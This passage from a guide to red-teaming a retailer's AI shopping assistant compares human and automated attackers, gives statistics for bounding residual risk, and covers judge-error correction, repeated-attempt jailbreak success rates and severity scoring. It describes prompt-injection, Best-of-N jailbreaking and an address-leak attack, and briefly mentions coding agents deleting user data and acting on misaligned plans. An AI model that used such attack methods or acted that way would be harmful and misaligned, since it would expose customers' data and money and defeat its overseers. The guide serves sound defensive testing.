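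Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each of them with at least one kind of hint, although sometimes only a detailed hint worked. They conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise a promising opening, and could usually exploit one once it was pointed out. This suggests that people could find openings for the tool to explore. For example, a call-centre worker at the retailer might notice that the assistant behaves oddly when an order arrives in two boxes, then ask the tool to try every variation.

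ARTEMIS also made mistakes that a person using a browser would have avoided. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server replied with a code that normally means success, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

The test conditions were artificial for both people and machines. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, and a commercial test usually lasts longer, at one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues expected that agents better at using graphical interfaces would overcome many of these problems, so the retailer should not rely on that weakness lasting.

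*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports more recent results from the training platform Hack The Box. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Automated result | Human result | Main imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | Solved 69.5% of challenges attempted | Solved 47.6% | Users who automated chose to do so and made far more attempts |
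| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Broke 69% of 29 scenarios | Broke 100% together; the best individual broke 75% | One run of the search faced hundreds of people |
| Lin and colleagues, December 2025 | 9 valid findings for the better version | 3 to 13 valid findings each, 49 distinct ones together | One run faced ten professionals |
| Wallace and colleagues, July 2026 | Broke 84% of scenarios | 13% | New attacks, refined on the target, faced attacks from an earlier contest |

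The studies from 2025 are fairly consistent if we separate the results for individuals from those for groups. A good automated attacker beat most individuals, came close to the best ones, and found less than a large group did. GPT-Red may be the first automated attacker to beat a large group at reaching fixed goals, but the contest is not enough to establish this because the group was also attacking 12 other models.

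The date of a comparison matters because automated attackers have improved quickly. In the GPT-4 era, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that did not work. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still wrote that experts routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed. Nine months later, GPT-5.5 matched the competitors' average without special training or a chance to practise. The targets also changed, so these results do not form a clean trend. Even so, a tool's loss to people in 2025 is weak evidence about the tools the retailer could use now.

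The human and automated categories in these comparisons also overlap. All ten professionals in the university study began with automated scanners. The strongest checked the scanners' output carefully by hand, while the weaker ones relied on it too much and missed opportunities. On Crucible, more than half of the cases counted as automated also included manual sessions. In practice, the retailer is choosing how to combine manual and automated testing.

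None of the four studies measured whether people or machines are better at noticing kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Gaikwad favours people for that work, but the evidence comes from separate studies rather than a direct comparison. Some of it even comes from an automated method, which found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages.

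Gaikwad also cites research indicating that human evaluators catch the failures their backgrounds prepare them to expect. A second fraud investigator may therefore add less to the retailer's team than its first warehouse worker.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving each side the tasks at which it has an advantage.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating known attacks after every change | Software | The work is routine, and people would be slow and inconsistent |
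| Reaching a stated goal, such as a refund that nobody is owed | Software first, in several separate runs, then skilled testers on whatever resisted | Software is persistent and cheap, but people broke every scenario that one search had failed to break |
| Finding harms missing from the plan | People with different knowledge of the business, helped by a model's suggestions | The ten professionals mostly found different things, and software has not yet matched people in a direct test of this |
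| Following up a suspicion | A person to point out the opening, software to try the variations | ARTEMIS often succeeded once it knew where to look |
| Confirming a serious finding | A program to check the records, then a person to reproduce the failure | Between 18% and 45% of ARTEMIS's submissions were invalid |

For the next release, the retailer's lead could list 20 goals and run the tool five times on each, starting afresh every time. If the tool fails to achieve six of them, the contractor who specialises in prompt injection should work on those six, with access to the logs of what the tool tried. The call-centre workers and the Spanish-speaking customer should start without the list, because their job is to find goals it missed.

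The director can therefore replace part of the team's work with the tool. It can take over most of the six days that the team spent on planned targets, perhaps leaving two for the contractor. The two days of free exploration and the two for repeating and reviewing attacks should stay.

A better experiment could change this division. Researchers would give several teams of people and several independent runs of a tool the same systems, access and budget. They would randomly assign testers to work with or without automation, to separate the effect of skill from that of method. Half of the tasks would have fixed goals and the rest would have none, and the researchers would count the distinct, confirmed failures that each side found alone. If the tools repeatedly found everything that people did, including harms missing from the brief, people could leave most of the attacking to them and concentrate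 on choosing goals and judging results. If people kept breaking scenarios that many separate runs of a tool had failed to break, they should get more of the red-teaming budget.

A simpler start would be a new human contest against GPT-5.6 Sol, since GPT-Red's success rate against that model is already known. If competitors could query the model as freely as GPT-Red does, their success rate would provide the human figure missing from the 2026 comparison.

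Gaikwad accepts that the case for testers from other countries would weaken if the harms that English tests miss turned out to be spread evenly across languages and jurisdictions. The retailer would then have less reason to choose testers by language, though it would still need people who know how its refunds work.

The retailer can also collect its own evidence by recording whether the tool or the contractor found each failure first. To keep the comparison fair, the lead should give the contractor a few goals that the tool has already achieved, without revealing which they are. If the contractor achieves those but finds nothing new in three releases, the lead can reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the contractor fails at those too, the lack of new findings may only mean that the retailer needs a better contractor.

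## Estimating the risk that testing did not find

Suppose the retailer's engineers have fixed every flaw the tool and the team found. The security lead has the tool generate 3,000 new attacks, sends each one once through the launch version's chat window, and finds no improper refunds in the refund ledger. The retailer expects 36,500 hostile attempts a year, and the operations director still needs to know whether annual losses will stay under $20,000.

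### What a clean run rules out

Let *p* be the chance that a single attack obtains a refund nobody is owed. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An assistant with a failure rate of 1% would almost never survive 3,000 attacks, but one with a rate of 0.01% would survive them about 74% of the time. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

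(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For other confidence levels, only the 0.05 changes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the formula to trained control programs, calculates that 45 clean trials are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

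For the retailer, 3/3,000 is 0.1%. At that rate, 36,500 attempts would produce about 37 bad refunds, or $7,300 a year if each is for the full $200. Mistakes by a judge don't affect this figure, because the ledger shows whether money was paid.

The $7,300 is a cautious limit, not a forecast, since the true loss could be zero. The 95% is not the chance that this assistant's loss will stay under $7,300, because that chance would also depend on how likely the lead thought a serious flaw was before the test.

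The assistant could have passed with up to three failures in 3,000 independent attacks. The retailer's limit is 100 bad refunds a year, a rate of 0.27%. Three failures would put the upper bound at about $18,900, which is within that limit, and a fourth would raise it to $22,300, which is over. If the engineers then fixed those failures, the lead would need to run the test again, because the old count would apply only to the earlier version.

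*CORE-RL* suggests saving money by adding trials only while the system could still meet its target. The lead can do this but should put the stopping rule in the test plan, because someone who keeps testing until the figure looks good will set the limit too low more than one time in twenty.

Halving the limit takes twice as many attacks. Kaur calculates that passing 520 prompts without a failure, the size of a well-known benchmark, supports an upper limit no lower than 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass that benchmark 59.4% of the time.

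Testing each safeguard separately greatly lowers the limit on the remaining risk only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the retailer's filter stops 3,000 attacks out of 3,000, and the model resists another 3,000 with the filter off. If failures are independent, multiplying the two limits of 0.1% gives one in a million, but a message worded to slip past the filter may also fool the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not assume independence. If both safeguards fail together at a rate *p*, each must fail at least that often, so 6,000 clean tests limit *p* to 3/6,000, or 0.05%, which is half the original limit.

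### Near-duplicates

The retailer's attacks were not independent, because the tool wrote 100 templates and made 30 variants of each. If the assistant resists one version of a story about a lost parcel, it will probably resist the other 29.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. The correlation is 0 if one variant's result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all variants of a template succeed or fail together. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, which reduces 3,000 trials to about 194 effective trials. The upper limit rises to 1.55%, or about $113,000 a year, which is more than five times the $20,000 limit that the assistant had comfortably met.

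Kaur recommends this correction only as a rough guide, because the formula behind the rule of three requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that none of a template's 30 variants gets a refund is (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)…(1 − *p*/30). When *p* is about 0.75%, there is a 5% chance that none of the 100 templates produces a refund.

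| Assumption about the 3,000 attacks | Upper 95% limit | Bad refunds a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10% | 37 | $7,300 |
| Correlation of 0.5, beta-binomial model | 0.75% | 274 | $55,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5, design effect | 1.55% | 566 | $113,000 |
| Correlation of 1, so only 100 real trials | 3.00% | 1,095 | $219,000 |

The two methods' results differ by a factor of two, but the assistant fails under both. It would pass only if the correlation were below about 0.06 by the design effect, or 0.15 by the beta-binomial model. The lead therefore needs good evidence that the correlation is low before using the $7,300, but doesn't need to know its precise value.

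The lead has to get that evidence from an earlier run in which some attacks succeeded, because every template has the same result in the clean run. The correlation is close to 1 if one template worked in nearly all its variants and the others never did, and close to 0 if the successes were scattered thinly over many templates. Kaur sees a hint of this clustering in the Claude 2 report, where one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. The repairs may have changed the correlation, so the lead should repeat the calculation with a higher value.

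Adding more variants of each template barely helps. If the correlation between variants is 0.5, 100 templates give no more information than 200 independent attacks, however many variants are sent, because of the design effect. To meet the $20,000 limit with 30 variants per template, the tool would need 566 templates, or about 17,000 clean attacks. About 1,100 clean, independent attacks, sent once each, would also meet the limit.

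The same problem is extreme with an adaptive attacker, which bases each attempt on the last reply. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. If ten campaigns all failed, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds would be 26%.

A single red-teaming campaign that fails to break a system can still be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have broken an unsafe one. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break the system being tested, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much, if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.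 But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attempt reduces the odds by only a third.

To estimate the 90%, testers need a system with a known flaw. The retailer's lead could reopen one of the repaired refund routes in a second copy of the shop and count how often the tool finds it. The tool may miss the route in some runs, just as Erdem's attackers sometimes missed known weaknesses.

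### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Leaks of customer data are harder to count than refunds, because the assistant might paraphrase an address or reveal it over several replies. Suppose a model judges the transcripts of a leak test and flags 4% of them. The lead has checked a sample and found that the judge flags 80% of real leaks (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of harmless transcripts (its specificity).

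The flagged share *q* contains both real leaks and false alarms:

*q* = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to find the true rate:

true rate = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer this is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. In 10,000 transcripts there would be about 256 real leaks. The judge would flag 205 of them, miss 51, and raise 195 false alarms. Nearly half of the flags would be wrong, but the corrected rate would be well above the retailer's 1% limit.

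The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample used to estimate the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a calibration set of transcripts that people have also labelled, and reporting a confidence interval. The set may have to be large because small differences in specificity change the corrected leak rate substantially. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the leak rate would fall to 1.3%, and at 99% it would rise to 3.8%. If the lead reads 200 harmless transcripts and the judge flagged four of them, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the leak rate anywhere from zero to more than 4%.

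*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. It also considers an alternative that starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the full set.

Both error rates must also stay the same across the whole set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, then used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The assumption is riskier in red teaming, where an attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The calibration transcripts should therefore come from the same attacker and the same version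 of the assistant as the test transcripts.

If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an impossible rate of −2.6%. The lead should then divide the rule-of-three limit by the sensitivity. For 3,000 independent attacks, that gives 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%.

### When attackers keep trying

The retailer's annual loss includes every expected attempt, so it doesn't matter whether one person makes 1,000 attempts or 1,000 people make one each. It may matter a great deal for a data leak, because a persistent attacker might need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. OpenAI reports a success rate of 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

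However, the 0.05% is an average over many test environments. If attacks always succeeded in one environment in 2,000 and never in the others, the average would be the same, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen environment would have only a 0.05% chance of succeeding at least once. The 39% is therefore the highest chance of success consistent with that average for an attacker who picks a target at random and learns nothing from the replies. An attacker who learns from them, or who knows which target is weak, could do better.

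Published success rates for repeated attempts are mostly well below what you would calculate by assuming the attempts are independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates for one attempt and for 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 for up to 200.

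| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% | VentureBeat |

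This is probably because attackers break the weak scenarios early and then spend most of their attempts on the strong ones. But persistence still raised the rates by a factor of four to 13, so a rate for single attempts understates the risk from a determined attacker.

Testers can rarely make thousands of attempts per scenario, so several researchers have tried to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered versions of 159 forbidden requests to AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The results roughly followed a power law, −log(success rate) = *aN*^−*b*, where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Using the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rates after as many as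 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the error by modelling how much success rates differ between requests. A simpler method is to try each request 100 times and put its observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts. This goes wrong when a request fails all 100 times, because its observed rate is zero and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a distribution of success rates across all the requests, much as the beta-binomial model does for templates. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

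The shape of that distribution is still in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues from tests on small open models that the power law's exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. If so, a law fitted to a short attack will underestimate the success of a long one, which would help explain why the predictions of Hughes and colleagues were low. Biroli's alternative extrapolates from 100 tries to 10,000, but it covers only attacks that make random changes in the same way each time. None of these forecasts applies to an attacker like GPT-Red, which revises its attack after each failure.

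Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a related problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A small test may produce no failures, even though millions of real messages will include a few that are much more dangerous. They measure the chance of a bad reply to each test message by sampling many replies or reading the model's own probabilities. They then take the ten highest chances, rescale them so that they lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of messages, and extend that line to larger numbers of messages.

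Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, they underestimated the worst message's risk 34% of the time. A factor of ten is too coarse for the retailer's decision, because a forecast of $7,300 could mean losses of $730 or $73,000. The method is more useful for warning that a system with no observed failures is close to producing some. It also assumes that the test messages come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to send messages unlike those tested.

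### Flaws that nobody has found

The lead can also estimate how many flaws both the tool and the team missed, using their results from before the repairs. Suppose the tool found 40 distinct flaws and the team found 25, 10 of which the tool also found, for a total of 55. Since the team found a quarter of the tool's flaws, it may have found about a quarter of all flaws. That suggests there were about 100 flaws, of which about 45 were missed by both.

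Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Chapman's formula adds a correction for small samples:

(40 + 1)(25 + 1)/(10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 96

That leaves about 41 flaws unseen. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small, and the approximate 95% range is 60 to 132 flaws in total. The estimate also depends on how the lead decides that two findings are the same flaw. If the lead matched 15 pairs instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to 66, and with five pairs it would rise to 177.

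The formula assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, people and tools both tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Shared blind spots make the error worse. If neither the people nor the tools tested the assistant in Polish, and 60 more flaws appear only in Polish, the formula will still give 96. The estimate of 41 unseen flaws is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

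The estimate will instead be too high if the lead tells the team to work only on goals that the tool failed to reach, because this makes the overlap small by design. For this calculation, both sides should search the same version and the same targets before they see each other's findings.

A count of flaws is a poor measure of risk, because one fault in the main refund form may affect more customers than 40 faults in a rarely used menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose estimating the chance that a user meets an undiscovered fault as *s*/*n*, where *s* is the number of faults seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. A fault seen only once suggests that there are others just as rare that nobody has seen.

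Suppose the retailer runs a pilot with 1,000 customer conversations, and six faults each appear in only one conversation. The estimate is 6/1,000, so about 0.6% of future conversations would contain a new fault. The lead must include the trouble-free conversations in the denominator. If 40 conversations had faults, dividing by 40 would give 15%, which is the chance that the next fault is new rather than the chance that the next conversation contains a new fault.

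The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is too high on average, but not in every sample. In their simulation of 20 equally common faults, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples of 25 observations and 57% of samples of 50. The retailer should therefore not treat the 0.6% as a 95% limit.

Software testers already use this method to decide when to stop running a testing tool. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as estimating the probability that the next generated input will discover something new. If a tool found 40 flaws in 20,000 attacks, and 12 of those flaws appeared only once, about one in 1,700 further attacks would find a new flaw. But that figure depends on the attacks the tool tends to write, and customers and criminals will write different ones.

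### Attacks unlike the ones in the test

None of these calculations covers attacks that differ from the sample. Kaur shows that a test run with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the testers can justify a link between the test results and real use.

The same model's failure rate can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. Even if those had been independent trials, the upper limit on the attack's success rate would have been 1.5%. In a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.1% of single attempts in the results that Schneier quotes, 62 times its failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections (0.05%). After about 6,000 attacks on a live AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying a system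 in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Kaur also compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real messages were ordinary requests, so this does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

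The retailer can narrow the gap by calculating a separate limit for each kind of attack. The 3,000 chat attacks included no receipts, and the earlier automated run included only 40 attempts to get a refund using one. With no failures in 40 independent trials, the upper limit is 7.2%. If one hostile attempt in ten uses a receipt, receipt attacks alone could cost the retailer about $53,000 a year.

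The lead should then tell the director where each number came from.

| Input | Retailer's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds in the chat test | 0 of 3,000 | Measured in the refund ledger |
| Largest refund without approval | $200 | Measured by trying to issue $201 |
| Correlation between variants | 0.5 | Estimated from an earlier version |
| Hostile attempts | 100 a day | Estimated from past fraud |
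| Share of attempts that use receipts | One in ten | The fraud investigator's judgement |
| Chance that someone invents a new kind of attack | No figure | Judgement |

Some of what a red team learns cannot be expressed as a failure rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. A call-centre worker's warning that the night shift approves refunds in batches is useful even though nobody can put a percentage on it. If the lead invented a percentage and added it to the measured loss, the total would look more certain than it is.

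The director can still compare a risk of this kind with the limit. Suppose the lead repeats the chat test with 3,000 distinct attacks and again finds no failures. The upper bound from testing would then be about 37 bad refunds a year, leaving room for 63 more from all untested routes combined. If a fraud ring found a route that always worked and used it 100 times a day, it would exceed that allowance on the first day. The director should therefore ask the fraud investigator how likely a ring is to find such a route, and ask the night shift how many $199 refunds would go out before anyone noticed.

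## Recording findings so that others can act on them

A call-centre worker on the retailer's red team tells the assistant that a parcel went to the wrong house, and gives an order number that belongs to another customer. The assistant replies with that customer's address. The customer is invented, because the team is attacking the copy of the shop, but the live assistant would have the same fault. The engineer who has to fix it did not see the test, so a finding recorded only as "the assistant leaks addresses" does not give them enough to work from.

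### What a finding should contain

The tester repeats the request in 20 new conversations and gets the address in three. The engineers make a first repair, the tester tries another 20 times, and the record now looks like this:

| Field | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Build 14, with its exact model version, written instructions and filter settings; website chat |
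| Tester or tool | A call-centre worker, by hand |
| Threat | Someone with an ordinary account wants a stranger's address |
| Steps to reproduce | Full transcript and tool log attached; start a new conversation each time |
| Successes out of attempts | 3 of 20 |
| Judge | The security lead, who compared each reply with the invented customer's record |
| Severity, with reasons | High: the request takes no skill, and nobody can take an address back once a stranger has it |
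| Affected people | Any customer whose order number a stranger can see or guess |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the order system, by name |
| Fix | A new written instruction not to disclose addresses |
| Retest | 0 of 20 |
| Status | Open |

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on flaw reporting. AI developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because laws vary by place, where the user was. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

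The status is still "open" because 20 clean repeats are weak evidence that the repair worked. Before the repair, the attack succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts, a rate of 15%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If the true rate was 15% and the repair only halved it, the tester would still have a 21% chance of seeing 20 clean repeats. By the formula for clean runs, the leak rate after 20 clean repeats could still be as high as about 14%, close to the 15% measured before the repair. The retailer's plan requires a rate under 1%, which would take 299 clean repeats to show.

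Those 299 repeats cover only one wording, so the retest also needs variants, such as a birthday present or a mistaken delivery to an office, each counted separately.

Adding a written instruction makes the model less likely to disclose an address, but the order system still sends it the address. If the engineers change the order system so that it returns details only for the logged-in customer's own orders, the model can't disclose another customer's address by this route. They can also test that rule without going through the model. The lead should still run the 299 repeats, which a tool can do cheaply overnight.

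Only a successful retest should change the status to "closed". If the retailer decides to leave the flaw unfixed, the status should be "accepted", with a link to the director's signed decision.

### From thousands of machine results to a few findings

Suppose the automated tool attacks an early build 20,000 times and its judge flags 2,400 transcripts. That is too many to assign as separate repairs, so the lead sets aside invalid attacks and broken runs, then has software group nearly identical transcripts, leaving perhaps 180 groups.

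The next step is to sort the 180 groups of attacks by cause, since attacks with similar wording don't always share one. A story about a lost parcel and a story about a divorce may both trick the assistant because the order system never checks who is asking, while two nearly identical refund requests may exploit different faults. An engineer can test a suspected cause by repairing it in a copy of the system and replaying attacks from all 180 groups. Those that stop working probably share that cause, unless the repair has made the assistant refuse more requests in general. Replaying some legitimate requests would show whether it has.

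Suppose this leaves nine suspected causes. A person reads several transcripts for each and tries to reproduce the failure from the written steps. If two turn out to be mistakes by the judge, the retailer has seven findings. The lead should also look at flagged transcripts that fit no group, because a failure that appears once may be the only sign of a serious fault.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a similar process on GPT-OSS-20B. Their tool generated up to 1,000 attacks and scored the replies. Experts rated the validated failures and audited a sample of results to estimate how many were false alarms. The team found 47 distinct vulnerabilities in six categories. Doubling the limit to 2,000 attacks added only two more vulnerabilities.

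A count of findings is a poor summary. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring the tool to cover every category, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories. A report that gave only the totals would make the runs with and without that requirement look almost equally thorough. The retailer's report should therefore list the findings by type of harm, next to the coverage table.

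The lead should keep the raw logs after grouping the results. Erdem could correct the false count of refusals by Claude only because the full logs still existed. Somebody can also use the logs to regroup the results if a "single cause" turns out to be two. Each finding should link to all its transcripts, so that whoever retests it can replay every variant, not just the clearest example. Logs from live customers need more care than those from the copy of the shop, since they may contain real addresses.

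### Rating severity

The engineers need to know which of the seven findings to fix first, and the director needs to know which could delay the launch. Several severity schemes are available.

| Scheme | What the assessor rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, the usual scheme for software flaws | How an attack works, and the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability | A score from 0 to 10 |
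| SSVC, a decision tree for software flaws | Questions such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw | A priority for action |
| AIVSS, for AI agents | A CVSS score, ten features of the agent, the maturity of the attack and the strength of the safeguards | A score from 0 to 10 |
| The score of Wei and colleagues | Severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility | A score from 1 to 10 |
| OpenAI's scale for misbehaviour by coding agents | How strongly a reasonable user would object, and whether the act is part of a wider plan | A level from 0 to 4 |

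CVSS suits the address leak fairly well because the leak breaches confidentiality, but it suits jailbreaks badly. If a customer gets the assistant to explain how to forge a receipt, nobody has stolen data, altered a record or shut anything down, so the score may be low even if the advice is very useful to a fraudster. CVSS also has no field for an attack's success rate, such as three in 20 attempts.

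Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS, SSVC and two other established schemes to 56 published attacks on language models. The ratings varied little across attacks, so the schemes did little to help rank them. The evidence is suggestive at best, because three language models did the rating and the researchers averaged their scores, which tends to hide differences. In a check on known software flaws, the models mostly agreed with the official CVSS ratings but differed on at least one SSVC answer for nearly every flaw. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the models' reasoning, but a panel of security experts would have been a better test.

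OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, is developing AIVSS to account for what an agent can do. Version 0.8 uses this formula:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

*F* is the total for ten features, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

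Suppose the address leak scores 5.0 under CVSS and the assistant's features add up to 4.5. With a working attack and weak safeguards, the result is 7.2, which is "high". If the lead considers the new written instruction a partial safeguard, the score falls to 6.0, which is "medium". The label therefore depends on how well the lead thinks the repair works, which the retest is supposed to measure. With strong safeguards, the score would be 4.8, which is below the original CVSS score that OWASP describes as a floor.

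Most of the ten features describe the assistant as a whole, so its flaws will usually get similar values of *F*. AIVSS is therefore more useful for comparing the same flaw in a cautious assistant and a powerful one than for ranking flaws within one assistant. When the AIVSS score is much higher than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools, before fixing the underlying fault. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking a 9.7 above a 9.4, because the differences between scores have no fixed meaning.

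Wei and colleagues designed their scheme for AI, but it mixes harm with scientific interest. Severity counts for 40% of the score, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility count for 20% each. If the leak gets 9 for severity, 7 for breadth, 2 for novelty and 3 for reproducibility, the total is 6.0, below the threshold of 7 for a serious vulnerability. If nobody had seen such a leak before and it got 9 for novelty, the total would be 7.4, even though the customer whose address leaked would be no worse off. The low rating for reproducibility is also misleading, because an attacker who succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

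Unlike the software schemes, OpenAI's scale takes into account whether an act appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Level 4 is only for acts that do, and deleting a user's cloud data without asking is level 3. This distinction helps researchers who are looking for scheming, but it may not matter to a user who has lost the data.

The retailer could manage with three severity levels and a written reason for each rating. "High" could mean that the flaw exposes personal data or could cost more than the annual refund limit, "medium" that it costs money within that limit, and "low" that it only annoys customers. The lead should record the attack's success rate separately, so that a rare but serious failure does not end up in the middle of the list.

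### Four documents for different readers

| Document | Main reader | What the reader needs to do | Entry for the address leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The engineer | Reproduce and repair the flaw | The full record, with transcripts |
| Risk register entry | The operations director | Decide what to do about the risk, and follow it over time | "A stranger may obtain a customer's address", with the owner, the current limit on the rate and a link to the finding |
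| Test report | The director, and later an auditor | Judge how much the testing proves | One finding among seven, with what the team tried and what it left out |
| Public system card | Customers, buyers and researchers | Decide how far to trust the system | The type of failure, the repair and the retest result |

A register entry can cover several findings, such as when an address might leak through order questions and through delivery updates. An entry can also describe a risk with no findings yet. "Fraud through uploaded receipts" belongs in the register even though nobody has made it work, because the team has barely tested receipts. Entries link to any findings they cover so that the director can check what a short label such as "minor privacy error" means.

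The test report should list the untested areas named in the lead's signed opinion and any the team barely tested, such as receipts. Its first page should give the date and build number. CSET recommends treating red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions, because the model, its safeguards and the make-up of the red team all change. If the retailer launches build 16, a report on build 14 is only partial evidence about it.

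NIST's *Manage*, part of the guidance for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, covers the risks that remain after this work. Under outcome Manage 1.4, an organisation documents the "negative residual risks" to downstream acquirers of the system and to end users. The retailer is a downstream acquirer of the licensed model, and its customers are the end users. NIST defines these risks as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but harms as different as a leaked address and a $200 refund can't be added together, so in practice the document will be a list.

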